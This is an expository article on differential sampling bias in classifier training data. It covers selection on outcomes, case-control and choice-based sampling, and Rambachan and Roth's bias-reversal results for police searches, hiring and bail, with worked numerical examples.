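# How differential sampling bias in training data carries into a classifier's predictions

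## What differential sampling bias is

Differential sampling bias is a flaw in training data that arises when members of some subgroup are included at rates that depend on their outcomes. For example, a hospital's archive may hold nearly every patient who developed a certain disease but only a fraction of the similar people who stayed well. The disease then looks more common in the archive than it is among the people the model will be used on, so a model that learns the archive's pattern accurately will overstate their risk.

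Epidemiologists and economists deliberately collected such lopsided data long before machine learning researchers studied the problem, because it saves money. They also worked out which conclusions remain valid when data is sampled this way. Predicted probabilities are not valid without a correction.

### Rates, odds and selection

A probabilistic classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns the probability that an event happens. The items in the description, such as age or number of previous arrests, are called features, and statisticians write them together as x. The outcome, Y, equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a lender's classifier returns 0.07 for an applicant, the figure should mean that about 7 in 100 such applicants default. Calibration is this agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

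The target population is the people or cases the classifier will make predictions about in practice. The training data are the records it learned from. Selection is the process that decides which members of the target population enter the training data with a recorded outcome. It can be deliberate or a side effect of something else. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, a situation that researchers call selective labels.

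For people with features x, the true rate p(x) is the probability that Y = 1 in the target population, and the sampled rate p̃(x) is the same probability in the training data. A classifier is consistent if its predictions converge to the sampled rate at every x as the training data grow. (A misspecified model cannot do this with any amount of data, because its form cannot match the sampled rates, just as a straight line cannot fit a curve.) Consistency is normally desirable, but it guarantees an error when the two rates differ, because nothing in the training data moves the predictions towards p(x). The prediction bias, which is the predicted probability minus the true rate, converges to p̃(x) − p(x).

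The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a rate of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose selection keeps a fraction π(1) of the people with Y = 1 at some x, and a fraction π(0) of those with Y = 0. Selection then multiplies the odds of Y = 1 at that x by π(1)/π(0), whatever the odds were before.

### The definition

*Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) defines differential sampling bias as a form of sample selection bias in which, for some subgroup G, the distribution of the outcome given the features differs between the sampled data and the population. G can be any part of the population defined by feature values, such as women, or white women under 25. Formally, G has bias Δ towards Y = 1 if, at every x in G, the odds of Y = 1 in the training data are Δ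 times the true odds. The paper assumes that Δ is greater than 1, which loses no generality because one can always swap which outcome counts as 1.

When selection is the cause, this distortion factor, Δ, is the probability that a case with Y = 1 enters the data, divided by the probability that a case with Y = 0 *and the same features* does. Keeping 90% of the positives (the cases with Y = 1) and 45% of the negatives gives Δ = 2, and so does keeping 2% and 1%, so the size of a data set doesn't show how distorted it is.

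The phrase "the same features" is an important part of the definition. Suppose half of 100 old people are ill and a tenth of 100 young people are, so the overall rate of illness is 30%. A clinic that records all of the old people and a random half of the young will see a rate of about 37%, so ill people are over-represented in its files. But the rate within each age group is unchanged, so the sampling does not distort a classifier that uses age as a feature. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2022) make the same point about regression with missing data in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*: selection can be associated with the outcome and still be independent of it given the features.

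The formal definition assumes that one Δ holds throughout the subgroup. Writing down a Δ for a single x requires no assumption, since any two rates strictly between 0 and 1 have some ratio of odds. Some selection processes will have a constant Δ across the subgroup, but in many it will be only roughly constant. Ravishankar and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion in their police data may vary from one combination of features to another, and they use a constant Δ as a simplification.

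### A subgroup of 1,000

Suppose G contains 1,000 people with the same features, 200 of whom have Y = 1. The table shows three ways they might enter the training data.

| Who enters the training data | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Rate of Y = 1 | Odds | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Every positive, half the negatives | 200 | 400 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Half of everyone | 100 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |

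In the second row, a consistent classifier will learn to predict 1/3 for people whose true rate is 1/5. In the third row, the subgroup has lost more records (500 rather than 400), but the rate is unchanged.

The third row shows scarcity alone. Ravishankar and colleagues state explicitly that a subgroup does not have differential sampling bias if it is under- or over-sampled but its outcome rate at given features is unchanged. Scarcity can still cause random error. If only 50 of the 1,000 people enter the data, the expected number of positives is 10, but the sample could easily contain 7 or 13, and the classifier's estimate would then be off. More data reduces this error but not the bias in the second row, where a million records would still give the wrong rate, 1/3, only more precisely.

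An old illustration shows how harmless uneven coverage can be on its own. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, generated 1,000 artificial points with a single feature, fitted a logistic curve, then threw points away so that those with low values of the feature became rare. The curve fitted to the remaining points was the same. (Some kinds of model do react to such thinning, but that is a fact about the model; the rate at each x is intact.)

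People use "sampling bias" for both things, which causes confusion. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, criticize this inconsistency and define two variants, one for training sets that are too small and one for training sets in which the proportions of the groups differ from those in the population. They measure each by how much it changes the gap between groups in, for example, false positive rates. Neither variant requires selection to depend on the outcome, so both belong with the third row of the table. However, one remedy they tested does make selection depend on the outcome. They collected extra records only from members of the protected group with positive outcomes, and they report that balancing the data by outcome reduced discrimination more than simply collecting more records from the group. But if the original records were representative,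 this remedy introduces the other kind of sampling bias. The extra records give the group a Δ above 1, so a consistent classifier trained on the enlarged data would overstate the group's probabilities.

Wrongly recorded outcomes are a separate problem from differential sampling. Suppose all 1,000 people enter the data, but a clerk marks a quarter of the negatives as positives. This raises the number of recorded positives from 200 to 400 and the rate from 0.2 to 0.4. Someone who saw only this group's rate could not distinguish the clerk's mistakes from selection with a Δ of about 2.7. Comparing groups with different true rates can reveal the difference. In a group with a true rate of 0.5, the same share of mistakes would produce a recorded rate of 0.625, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7, whereas a selection rule that keeps a fixed share of positives and a fixed share of negatives would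 multiply the odds by the same number in both groups. The repairs also differ, because correcting for selection requires accounting for the absent people, while correcting recording errors requires rechecking the people who are present.

In practice, differential sampling bias can be hard to distinguish from measurement bias. Ravishankar and colleagues give arrests for marijuana possession as an example of differential sampling bias, because police in the United States arrested Black people at much higher rates although use was about equally common across the population. If a data set includes only people whose drug use was established, and policing determined who those people were, the bias comes from selection. If it includes everyone and treats "arrested" as a stand-in for "uses marijuana", every user who wasn't arrested is mislabeled, which is measurement bias. Ravishankar and colleagues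 leave measurement bias for future work.

### Data from another place or time

The 2023 definition also includes concept shift, which involves no uneven sampling. Concept shift occurs when the relation between features and outcome differs between the setting that supplied the data and the setting where the classifier will be used. If one in three defendants with certain features reoffends in one county and one in five in another, a classifier trained in the first county and used in the second will predict 1/3 where the true rate is 1/5, as in the second row of the table. This happens even if the first county's records are complete and correct. Ravishankar and colleagues count this as differential sampling bias, along with the use of old records after patterns of reoffending have changed.

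The arithmetic is the same for differential sampling bias and concept shift, which is the argument for treating them together. The paper simulates concept shift by resampling public records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica journalists had compiled to study the commercial risk tool COMPAS. The women in the training portion were redrawn with replacement, and those who were later rearrested were given Δ times the weight of those who were not. A classifier trained on the result cannot distinguish a county where women reoffend more from one that is missing records of women who did not reoffend.

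Under concept shift, Δ is still a ratio of odds but no longer a ratio of selection probabilities, and there are no missing people whom more careful data collection could have found. There is also less reason to expect Δ to be the same for everyone. A rule that discards half the negatives does so for everyone it applies to, whereas two counties may differ a lot for young defendants and hardly at all for old ones.

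Both versions depend on what one chooses to call the truth. The paper's other data set covers 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion of weapon possession, with the race of the stopped person as the outcome. This outcome has no obvious true rate, so the paper compares the actual stops with those that a stricter policy would have allowed, which had at least an estimated 10% chance of turning up a weapon. That policy would have kept 4.8% of the stops and found 46% of the weapons, and the share of stopped people who were neither Black nor Hispanic would have risen from 9% to 23%. The paper calls the stricter policy "less biased" rather than unbiased, because it still reflects where officers chose to patrol. Ideally one would have a reference sample, meaning records with outcomes that represent the target population and are free of the distortion. Without one,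 Δ measures the distance from whatever comparison is used, which may itself be wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest form is the case-control study, in which researchers draw one sample of people with a disease and another of people without it, then compare their histories. The biostatistician Norman Breslow traces the design back at least to 1843, when a researcher named Guy asked whether men with consumption had worked in different trades from men with other illnesses. The design is useful for rare diseases because a random sample would contain few cases. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 people will contain about ten.

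The effect on a fitted model is known exactly for logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds equals an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal go through the standard result that if cases enter the sample with probability π(1) and controls with probability π(0), the intercept shifts by the logarithm of Δ = π(1)/π(0), while the weights on the features are still estimated correctly. An epidemiologist who wants to know by how much smoking multiplies the odds of a disease can ignore the shift, because the answer depends only on the weights, but the user of a classifier can't, because a predicted probability includes the intercept. If the distortion affects only a subgroup, the shift changes the weight for belonging to that subgroup, so the epidemiologist's conclusion about the subgroup is wrong too.

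Econometricians encountered the same structure when studying people's choices. Hosek (1979), in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*, describes choice-based sampling as selecting people according to the choices they have made, which lets a researcher gather enough examples of an uncommon choice. Manski and Lerman (1977) gave the founding treatment in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*. They note that, to find out how people travel to work, it is often cheaper to question transit users at the station and drivers at the parking lot than to visit commuters at home. The proportions in the sample then depend on how many interviewers work at each place. Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, treats choice-based and case-control sampling as one problem, and notes that early studies such as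 Manski and Lerman's covered only the case in which the population shares are known exactly. He uses "distortion factor" for a slightly different quantity, the share of a choice in the sample divided by its share in the population. With two outcomes, Δ is his factor for Y = 1 divided by his factor for Y = 0. In the second row of the table, these factors are 5/3 and 5/6, so Δ is again 2.

Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, dealt with samples that nobody designed, unlike those discussed so far. Data on women's wages cover only women who work, and whether a woman works depends partly on the wage she could earn. Heckman wrote one equation for the wage and another for whether the wage appears in the data. If the unmeasured influences on the two are independent, the incomplete sample only makes the estimates less precise. If they are not, the estimates mix influences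 on the wage with influences on whether it is observed, so having children may seem to lower a woman's wage when it affects only whether she takes a job. Heckman noted that analysts can also introduce this bias themselves, for instance by keeping only the families that stayed together throughout a survey.

Zadrozny, crediting Heckman, extended the problem to classifiers. She sorted selection processes by whether they depend on nothing, the features alone, the outcome alone, or both. She reserved the name "sample selection bias" for dependence on the features alone, which she considered the most important case in practice. Her definition therefore differs from the 2023 paper's, which excludes that case, where p̃(x) equals p(x).

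Selection on the outcome alone gives the same Δ everywhere. It is common in medical imaging, where *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) describes how clinicians may assemble a data set with equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases. If 1% of the target population has the disease, an even split means a Δ of 99. Zadrozny pointed to existing corrections for this case, but when selection depends on both features and outcome, she saw no hope of learning the right relation without additional variables that account for who was selected. Differential sampling bias in a subgroup G is formally an example of this second case, since selection depends on the outcome inside G but not outside it. It is more tractable than her verdict suggests if Δ is constant within G and the affected subgroup is known, because the distortion then depends on a single unknown number.

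## Deciding whether a selection process causes the bias, and in which direction

Δ compares the sampled rate with the true rate, but the training data contain only the sampled rate. The first judgment therefore has to be based on who or what decided which cases were included, and what that decision depended on. This is often enough to determine whether there is a distortion and in which direction, even when its size is unknown.

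### The test

Among people with the same features, if positives are more likely than negatives to enter the training data, Δ is above 1 and a consistent classifier overstates the probability. If negatives are more likely to enter, the classifier understates it. Selection therefore causes no distortion exactly when it is independent of the outcome *given the model's features*.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, derive the condition from Bayes' rule. For people with features x,

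true rate / sampled rate = P(enters the data | x) / P(enters the data | x, Y = 1).

The right-hand side is 1 only if positives enter the data as often as people with those features in general.

In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) describe the selection process with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. They prove the stronger result that the true rate can be recovered from the selected data if and only if the graph implies this independence. When it doesn't, no method can find the true rate from those data without further assumptions or outside information, however many records there are. Their proof for the simplest case constructs two populations that produce identical data after selection. For example, suppose half the people at some x have Y = 1, and selection keeps 80% of the positives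 and 40% of the negatives. The selected data will show a rate of 2/3, just as they would if two-thirds of the people had Y = 1 and selection ignored the outcome.

So one can't normally run the test on the training data. One has to argue for the independence from knowledge of the process. (Holding back part of the data for checking doesn't help, because the same selection produced that part too.)

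### Selection on features, group and outcome

Pfohl and colleagues worked out what happens to an optimal model when it moves from the selected data to the full population. The relevant properties they examined are calibration within each group and what they call sufficiency, which means that a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. The table adds a column for Δ to their results for a model that has group membership among its features.

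| Selection depends on | Δ | Calibrated within each group? | Same meaning of a score in every group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, group, or both | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only | One number for everyone | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Outcome and group | One number per group | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome and features | Varies with the features | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Even when a correct estimate isn't guaranteed, it is still possible, because errors can cancel. But if selection depends only on the outcome and favors one outcome over the other, the estimated rate is wrong for every true rate strictly between 0 and 1.

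The first row holds only if the model has the relevant features. Suppose two groups of 100 people look alike apart from group membership, with Y = 1 for 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second. Selection keeps half of the first group and all of the second. A model that uses group membership learns rates of 0.2 and 0.4, which are correct. A model without it learns 50/150, or 0.33, while the true rate across both groups is 0.30, so Δ is about 1.17. For the second model, selection by group acts as selection on the outcome, because group membership carries information about the outcome that the model lacks. If group membership carried no such information, leaving it out would not cause this bias.

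When selection depends only on the outcome, it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, Δ. If Δ is 2, a true rate of 0.5 becomes 0.67 in every group, so a score of 0.67 always means a true rate of 0.5. The scores are wrong, but dividing the odds by Δ corrects them for every group.

This is no longer true when selection also depends on the group. Pfohl and colleagues simulated both situations, training models on 50,000 selected cases and checking them on 20,000 cases from the unselected population. In one simulation, positives entered the data with probability 0.8 and negatives with probability 0.4, a Δ of 2. In another, negatives entered with probability 0.8 in both groups, while positives entered with probability 0.5 in one group (Δ = 0.625) and 0.25 in the other (Δ = 0.3125). If two people, one from each of these groups, both have a true rate of 0.5, a consistent classifier will predict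 0.38 for the first and 0.24 for the second. The calibration curves of the fitted models matched the theory.

### When the decision-maker knows more than the model

Many selection processes cannot depend directly on the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. A loan officer, for example, doesn't know who will default. The records of past loans can still easily fail the test.

Suppose the officer interviews applicants and lends to those who explain their plans well, and the bank's files record income and debts but not the interview. If people who explain their plans well also repay more often, then among applicants with identical files, those who got loans are safer on average than those who didn't. A model trained on past loans will then understate the risk of default for applicants in general. This happens even though the officer never saw the outcome, because the officer chose applicants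 using something that predicts repayment and is missing from the files.

This usual difficulty with selective labels disappears if the decision depended only on features the model has (and perhaps on chance), however harsh or unfair the decision was. A lender who refuses nine out of ten applicants from some neighborhood by lottery will have few records from there, but the default rate in those records will be undistorted. If the lender refuses *all* of them, there is no default rate to observe, and a model's predictions for the neighborhood are extrapolations from other places. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that past decisions can exclude whole subpopulations from labeled data in this way, including those for whom fairness matters most.

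The omitted information can cause bias even if it doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose that students' test scores depend on ability and coaching, that only ability affects how well they do later, and that a data set covers only coached students because it comes from a coaching company. One of the graphs in Bareinboim and colleagues has this structure. Coaching by itself is unrelated to later success, but it becomes relevant once the score is known. Coached students with a given score have less ability on average than uncoached students with the same score, because coaching supplied part of the score. A model trained on this data to predict later success from the score will therefore be too pessimistic about students in general.

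The direction of the error follows from a short formula. Among people with the same features,

sampled rate − true rate = Cov(outcome, selection) / (share selected).

The covariance is positive if the selected people have Y = 1 more often than those left out, and negative if less often. Its sign therefore depends on whether, among people who look the same in the data, the decision-maker favored those with higher or lower risk.

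### Separating selection from other errors

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, use a version of this formula to find out where an error comes from. They work at Microsoft Ads, where a model scores each advertisement for its relevance to a search, filters then discard many of the candidates, and an auction takes place among the survivors. They ask why a score that is well calibrated for all the candidates should be badly calibrated for the survivors. They group candidates with similar scores into bins and split the survivors' average error into three parts:

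- *Inherited error* is the average error that was already there before the filters acted.
- *Composition shift* arises because the survivors have a different mix of scores. If the model is accurate at low scores and too high at high ones, a filter that keeps mostly high-scoring ads makes the average error worse without changing anything at a given score.
- *Residual shift* arises because the survivors in a bin differ in their outcomes from the other candidates in it.

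Only the last of these can appear when the original score is perfectly calibrated. It is also the part that corresponds to differential sampling bias, with the score in place of the features.

Residual shift caused nearly all of the bias on the ad platform. Between the model's output and the auction, the average gap between predicted and observed relevance across bins rose from 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points in one region and from 1.9 to 8.1 in another, with the same model. The ads that reached the auction were relevant less often than their scores implied, by 7.3 and 7.8 points on average. Residual shift contributed 7.5 and 7.0 points, and the other two parts together came to less than a point in each region.

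The ad platform's score is accurate across all candidates but wrong for those the selector keeps. Differential sampling bias arises when a classifier is trained on the selected candidates and then applied to all of them. The same selection causes both errors, but with opposite signs. In an example from the paper, 1,000 candidates with scores near 0.10 include 100 positives, and a selector keeps 200 candidates, of whom 40 are positive. The score of 0.10 is too low for the selected candidates, whose positive rate is 0.20. A classifier trained on them would learn 0.20, which is too high for the full 1,000. The selector kept 40% of the positives and about 18% of the negatives, so Δ is 2.25.

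Somani and colleagues also give conditions under which calibration survives selection. In general, it survives if selection carries no information about the outcome beyond what the score contains. This holds if selection depends only on the score, or if the score is the best possible prediction from some features and selection depends only on those features. The researchers tested this on two public data sets by simulating selectors that kept a tenth of the cases. On Criteo's online ad data, selection moved the average error by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points when the selector and the score used the same features. When the selector had features withheld from the score, selection moved the error by 6.8 points in one direction or 7.7 in the other, depending on whether the selector kept the cases it ranked highest or lowest. This is good evidence that the miscalibration comes from the selector's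 extra information rather than from how many cases it removes.

In the second data set, on short videos, the score predicted whether a user would click on a video, and the selector ranked videos by whether the user would watch for long. Keeping the highest-ranked videos made the score too low, and so did keeping the lowest-ranked. One therefore can't assume that reversing the selection rule reverses the error, unless the quantity the selector uses rises steadily with the outcome at a given score.

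### Prejudiced police searches

A common saying about algorithms is "bias in, bias out": if prejudiced people produced the training data, the model will share their prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that selective labels can produce the opposite. (In what follows, "prejudice" refers to the decision-maker and "bias" to the data or predictions, except in the names of their results.)

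In their model, police officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. An officer sees recorded features x, such as age and location, and unrecorded ones, such as how the person is behaving. The officer gains 1 from finding contraband, loses c for each search, and gains an extra τ from searching a Black person. A larger τ means a more prejudiced officer. The officer therefore searches a white person if the probability that they are carrying contraband, given everything the officer sees, is at least c, and a Black person if it is at least c − τ. A data scientist then trains a model on the searches, with race among the features, to predict who is carrying contraband.

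The main theorem is that as τ rises, the model's predictions for Black people fall or stay the same, while its predictions for white people don't change. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the proof, each person's risk is the average risk for people with the same race and features, plus a deviation due to what only the officer sees. The officer searches people whose deviation is above some cutoff, so the sampled rate is the true rate plus the average deviation above the cutoff. Because deviations average zero across everyone with the same race and features, the average above the cutoff can't be negative, and the sampled rate is never below the true rate. A more prejudiced officer has a lower cutoff for Black people. Anyone searched only because of the lower cutoff has a smaller deviation than everyone the officer would have searched anyway, so the average deviation falls or stays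 the same, and so does the sampled rate. The cutoff for white people doesn't depend on τ, so the predictions for them don't change.

For example, suppose 300 Black pedestrians have the same recorded features, but officers can see from their behavior that 100 have a risk of 0.1, 100 a risk of 0.3 and 100 a risk of 0.5. The true rate across all 300 is 0.3.

| Officers search at a risk of at least | People searched | Contraband found | Sampled rate | Δ |
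|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 80 | 0.4 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 300 | 90 | 0.3 | 1 |

Searching a group at a lower risk threshold lowers its predicted risk, and in this example it also makes the prediction more accurate. If officers search everyone, the sampled rate is the true rate. If white and Black pedestrians have exactly the same risks, but officers search white pedestrians at a threshold of 0.4 and Black pedestrians at 0.2, the model will predict a risk of 0.5 for white people and 0.4 for Black people. An automated rule that searches anyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.45 will then search only the white people.

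The result needs three elements: selective labels, prejudice (a different search threshold for one race), and information that the officer has but the data do not include. Without selective labels, the data would include everyone's outcome and Δ would be 1. Δ would also be 1 without the officer's extra information, because searches would then depend only on the model's features, and a lower threshold would add records without changing the rate in them. Without prejudice, the distortion would remain, but officers would treat both races alike, so there would be no difference in treatment to reverse. In the example, the model would then predict 0.5 for both groups. Prejudice therefore changes the size of the bias for one group in this model but does not create it.

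Rambachan and Roth argue that anyone who considers the resulting search rule unfair to Black people should consider a rule trained on data from unprejudiced officers at least as unfair, because that second rule would treat white people the same way and search more Black people. They don't claim that the first rule is fair.

### What the model predicts matters

The result flips if the data scientist predicts a different outcome. One alternative is to predict the officer's decision to search, using records of everyone. Rambachan and Roth note that employers often train hiring algorithms this way, by predicting whom a manager would have picked. Another alternative is to predict whether the officer searched the person *and* found contraband, which counts everyone who wasn't searched as a negative. This is common in some medical applications, where the data show a disease only if a doctor tested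 for it.

Here are the rates that a consistent classifier would learn for the same 300 people.

| Officers search at a risk of at least | Contraband, among people searched | Being searched, among everyone | Searched with contraband found, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In the last two columns, harsher searching raises the predictions, so the model reproduces the prejudice. This happens because everyone is in the data regardless, and prejudice now changes the labels. In the previous section's terms, these are errors of measurement, and Δ can no longer be read as a ratio of selection probabilities.

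The last column also shows that a model can inherit a prejudice without overstating risk. Its predictions never exceed the true rate of 0.3, and they reach it only when officers search everyone. If officers use a search threshold of 0.4 for white people and 0 for Black people, the model predicts the true risk for Black people but little more than half the true risk for white people. Black people then look riskier only because the model understates the risk for white people.

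Knowing that the police were prejudiced is not enough to determine which way a model's predictions err. One also has to know which outcome the model predicts and for whom the data include that outcome.

### Hiring and bail

Prejudice produces more records about the targeted group in policing but fewer in hiring, because a prejudiced manager turns more of the group away. Rambachan and Roth show that even with fewer records, the manager's prejudice makes the model's predictions about the group more favorable. The manager sets a higher bar for Black applicants, so those who get hired are unusually good in ways their files don't record, and a model trained on past employees predicts that Black applicants with similar files are likely to do well.

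If the three risks in the example are instead probabilities of being a productive employee, a hiring bar of 0.2 gives a sampled rate of 0.4, and a bar of 0.4 gives 0.5. The more prejudiced manager again produces the more favorable model. But in hiring, prejudice makes the prediction less accurate, because a higher bar selects more strongly on information missing from the files.

Bail selects in the opposite direction, because judges release the people they consider safe. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes judges who demand more reassurance before they release a Black defendant. The Black defendants they release are then lower-risk than the white defendants they release, and a model trained to predict who fails to appear in court will learn this difference. If defendants' risks are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, a judge who releases people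 below 0.4 produces a sampled rate of 0.2 (Δ = 0.58), and a stricter judge who releases people below 0.2 produces a rate of 0.1 (Δ = 0.26). Both models understate the risk, and the stricter judge's model understates it more.

| Decision and predicted outcome | Whose outcome is recorded | Δ | Effect of more prejudice on Δ for the disfavored group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police search: carrying contraband | People who seem likely to carry it | Above 1 | Falls toward 1 |
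| Hiring: being productive | People who seem likely to be productive | Above 1 | Rises further above 1 |
| Bail: failing to appear in court | People who seem likely to appear | Below 1 | Falls further below 1 |

In each row, the predictions become more favorable to the disfavored group. They may also become more accurate, depending on whether prejudice causes more or fewer members of that group to be selected.

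A model that reverses an earlier manager's prejudice still makes errors, and these can be expensive for an employer. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares two ways for a firm to use a prejudiced manager's hiring records to screen applicants from a disadvantaged group. The firm can train a model on past hires to predict who is qualified, or train one on all past applicants to predict whom the manager would have accepted. Jin proved that the two are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. Below that level the firm earns more with the first model, which reverses the prejudice, and above it with the second, which copies it. This fits the arithmetic above, because the more prejudiced the manager was, the more the first model overstates how qualified the group's applicants are, and the more unqualified people the firm hires.

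### Leaving race out of the model

The theorem assumes that the model uses race as a feature, which the law may forbid. If the other features reveal a person's race perfectly, leaving race out changes nothing. Otherwise, leaving it out can increase or decrease the bias.

Rambachan and Roth give an example with a single yes-or-no feature that nearly all white people have and nearly all Black people lack. Suppose officers become more prejudiced, and the additional Black people they search are among the few with the feature. These searches find contraband less often than the earlier ones, so the predicted risk falls for everyone with the feature. Most of those people are white, so more prejudice against Black people makes the model more favorable to white people. If the additional Black people searched lack the feature, the benefit goes mainly to Black people, as in the original theorem.

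So the test has to be applied to the features the model will actually use. Dropping a feature can introduce a distortion, as in the example of the two groups of 100, or move an existing one from one group to another.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with data from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program, under which police could stop, question and search people on the street. Public records for 2008 to 2013 cover over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They suit the purpose unusually well because officers recorded their reason for each stop, such as a suspicious object the person was carrying. Rambachan and Roth could therefore hide the reason from the model and treat it as the information that only the officer had.

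They kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people in which officers made a search, so they knew the outcome in every case, and split these stops at random into two parts. They fitted a logistic regression on the first part to predict contraband from the recorded features, race and the officer's reason. They used it to estimate the risk for each case in the second part, then deleted the search from the record if the risk fell below a threshold, as if the officer had let the person go. They set separate thresholds for Black and white people, so they could create data sets with any amount of prejudice. They always kept half of the searches, and varied the share that were of Black people from 80% to 95%. They then trained new models without the officer's reason, and counted how many Black people fell in the top half of predicted risk.

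The results matched the theory. As prejudice rose, the model that predicted contraband among those searched ranked fewer Black people in the top half. The model that predicted searches and the one that counted unsearched people as negatives both ranked more Black people in the top half.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the simulated officers follow the theory's decision rule by construction, so the simulation isn't evidence that real officers do. It still shows that the effect is large enough to see with ordinary logistic regression and a finite amount of real data, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The design may also exaggerate the effect. The total number of searches is fixed, so each additional search of a Black person requires one fewer search of a white person. The threshold for white people therefore rises as the one for Black people falls. This raises white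 people's predicted risk, which stays constant in the theorem.

The "population" in the simulation consists of people whom officers actually searched, so selection had already shaped it. Officers chose whom to stop, whom to search and, it seems, which stops to report. *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), the NYPD Monitor's study for the federal court that oversees the department, found that officers filed no report for 23% of the people stopped in encounters that the officers had classed as stops. In audits of body-camera video in 2025, the NYPD Monitor found no report for 26% of the stops in its sample. These figures concern recent years, but if officers in 2008 to 2013 also tended not to file a report when a search found nothing, the records overstate how often searches succeeded.

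Reported stops under the program also fell from over 680,000 in 2011 to under 30,000 in 2025, a police spokesperson told Amsterdam News (2026). If officers now stop only the people they find most suspicious, a model trained on the old records would be learning from a different kind of stop than officers make today.

### How far the theory applies

The obvious objection to Rambachan and Roth is that their proof assumes unrealistically skilled officers. The officers must use information missing from the data to rank people by risk, and do it well enough that each time the threshold is loosened, the people added are safer. There is evidence both for and against officers having this skill.

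The theory implies that the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband, should rise when officers search less. In *Police Frisks*, Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke (2022) tested this using the sudden fall in frisks after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Hit rates from pedestrian frisks rose, and changes in crime, the number of people on the street and where police worked did not explain the rise. Their longer paper, *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (2023), reports that hit rates generally rose for vehicle stops as well. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, an earlier study of New York, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) found that Black and Hispanic people were disproportionately involved in stops with a low chance of success, which is also consistent with a lower threshold for some groups.

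By contrast, Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied speeding stops by highway troopers in Texas. Which trooper makes a stop at a given place and time is roughly random, so they could compare troopers who searched more or less often but faced similar drivers. (Researchers also use this kind of comparison, usually with judges, to estimate true rates.) Some troopers hardly ever searched anyone, while others searched 3% or more of the drivers they stopped. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband twice as often, so the hit rate didn't fall. It also didn't fall when they compared stops of the same driver by different troopers. They cite a similar result from New York, where a police policy that led to more searches and frisks in certain places left the hit rate unchanged.

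This is consistent with the theorem, which says only that predicted risk falls *or stays the same*, but if it stays the same, there is no real reversal. Δ could still differ from 1. Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers can't rank the drivers they might search, but troopers may still be able to tell those drivers from the rest. Suppose a third of drivers with given features look suspicious and have a risk of 0.4, while the others have a risk of 0.1. The true rate is 0.2. If troopers search only suspicious-looking drivers, chosen at random, the sampled rate is 0.4 and Δ is 2.67, whether they search a tenth of them or all of them. The model overstates everyone's risk, and prejudice doesn't change by how much.

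The prediction that Δ is above 1 for searches is safer than the prediction that more prejudice brings it closer to 1. The first requires only that officers do better than chance using information they see but the data omit, while the second requires that they also do so among people near the threshold, which the studies disagree about. Perhaps officers can make large distinctions but not small ones, which would explain why a steep fall in frisks changed the hit rate but ordinary differences between troopers didn't. Anyone who expects reversal in a particular data set should first check whether harsher decision-makers there have lower hit rates.

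Rambachan and Roth state several limits to their results. They assume that the outcome is recorded correctly, which excludes officers who plant evidence on Black people or ignore it when they find it on white people. Their theorems concern the best possible predictor with unlimited data, and a data scientist who does not try to correct for selection or satisfy a fairness criterion. The theorem still holds when officers misjudge risk at random, provided that their errors are unrelated to the person's actual risk and meet a technical condition.

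They also warn that other kinds of discrimination may give different results, such as when decision-makers judge some groups less accurately than others. Suppose officers can read white people's behavior but only guess about Black people. The Black people they search are then a random sample, so their sampled rate in the earlier example is the true rate of 0.3, while the sampled rate for white people searched at a threshold of 0.4 is 0.5. This looks just like reversal, but no officer has set a lower threshold for anyone.

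Officers might also stereotype. If they overestimate every Black person's risk by the same amount, the effect is the same as a lower threshold, and the theorem applies. But they might treat some harmless behavior as suspicious in Black people and overlook the behavior that really signals contraband. In the example, suppose this leads them to search the people with risks of 0.1 and 0.3 but not those with a risk of 0.5. The sampled rate would be 0.2 and Δ would be 0.58, so the model would *understate* the risk, even though the officers were trying to search the people with the highest risk.

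## Calculating the error in the predictions

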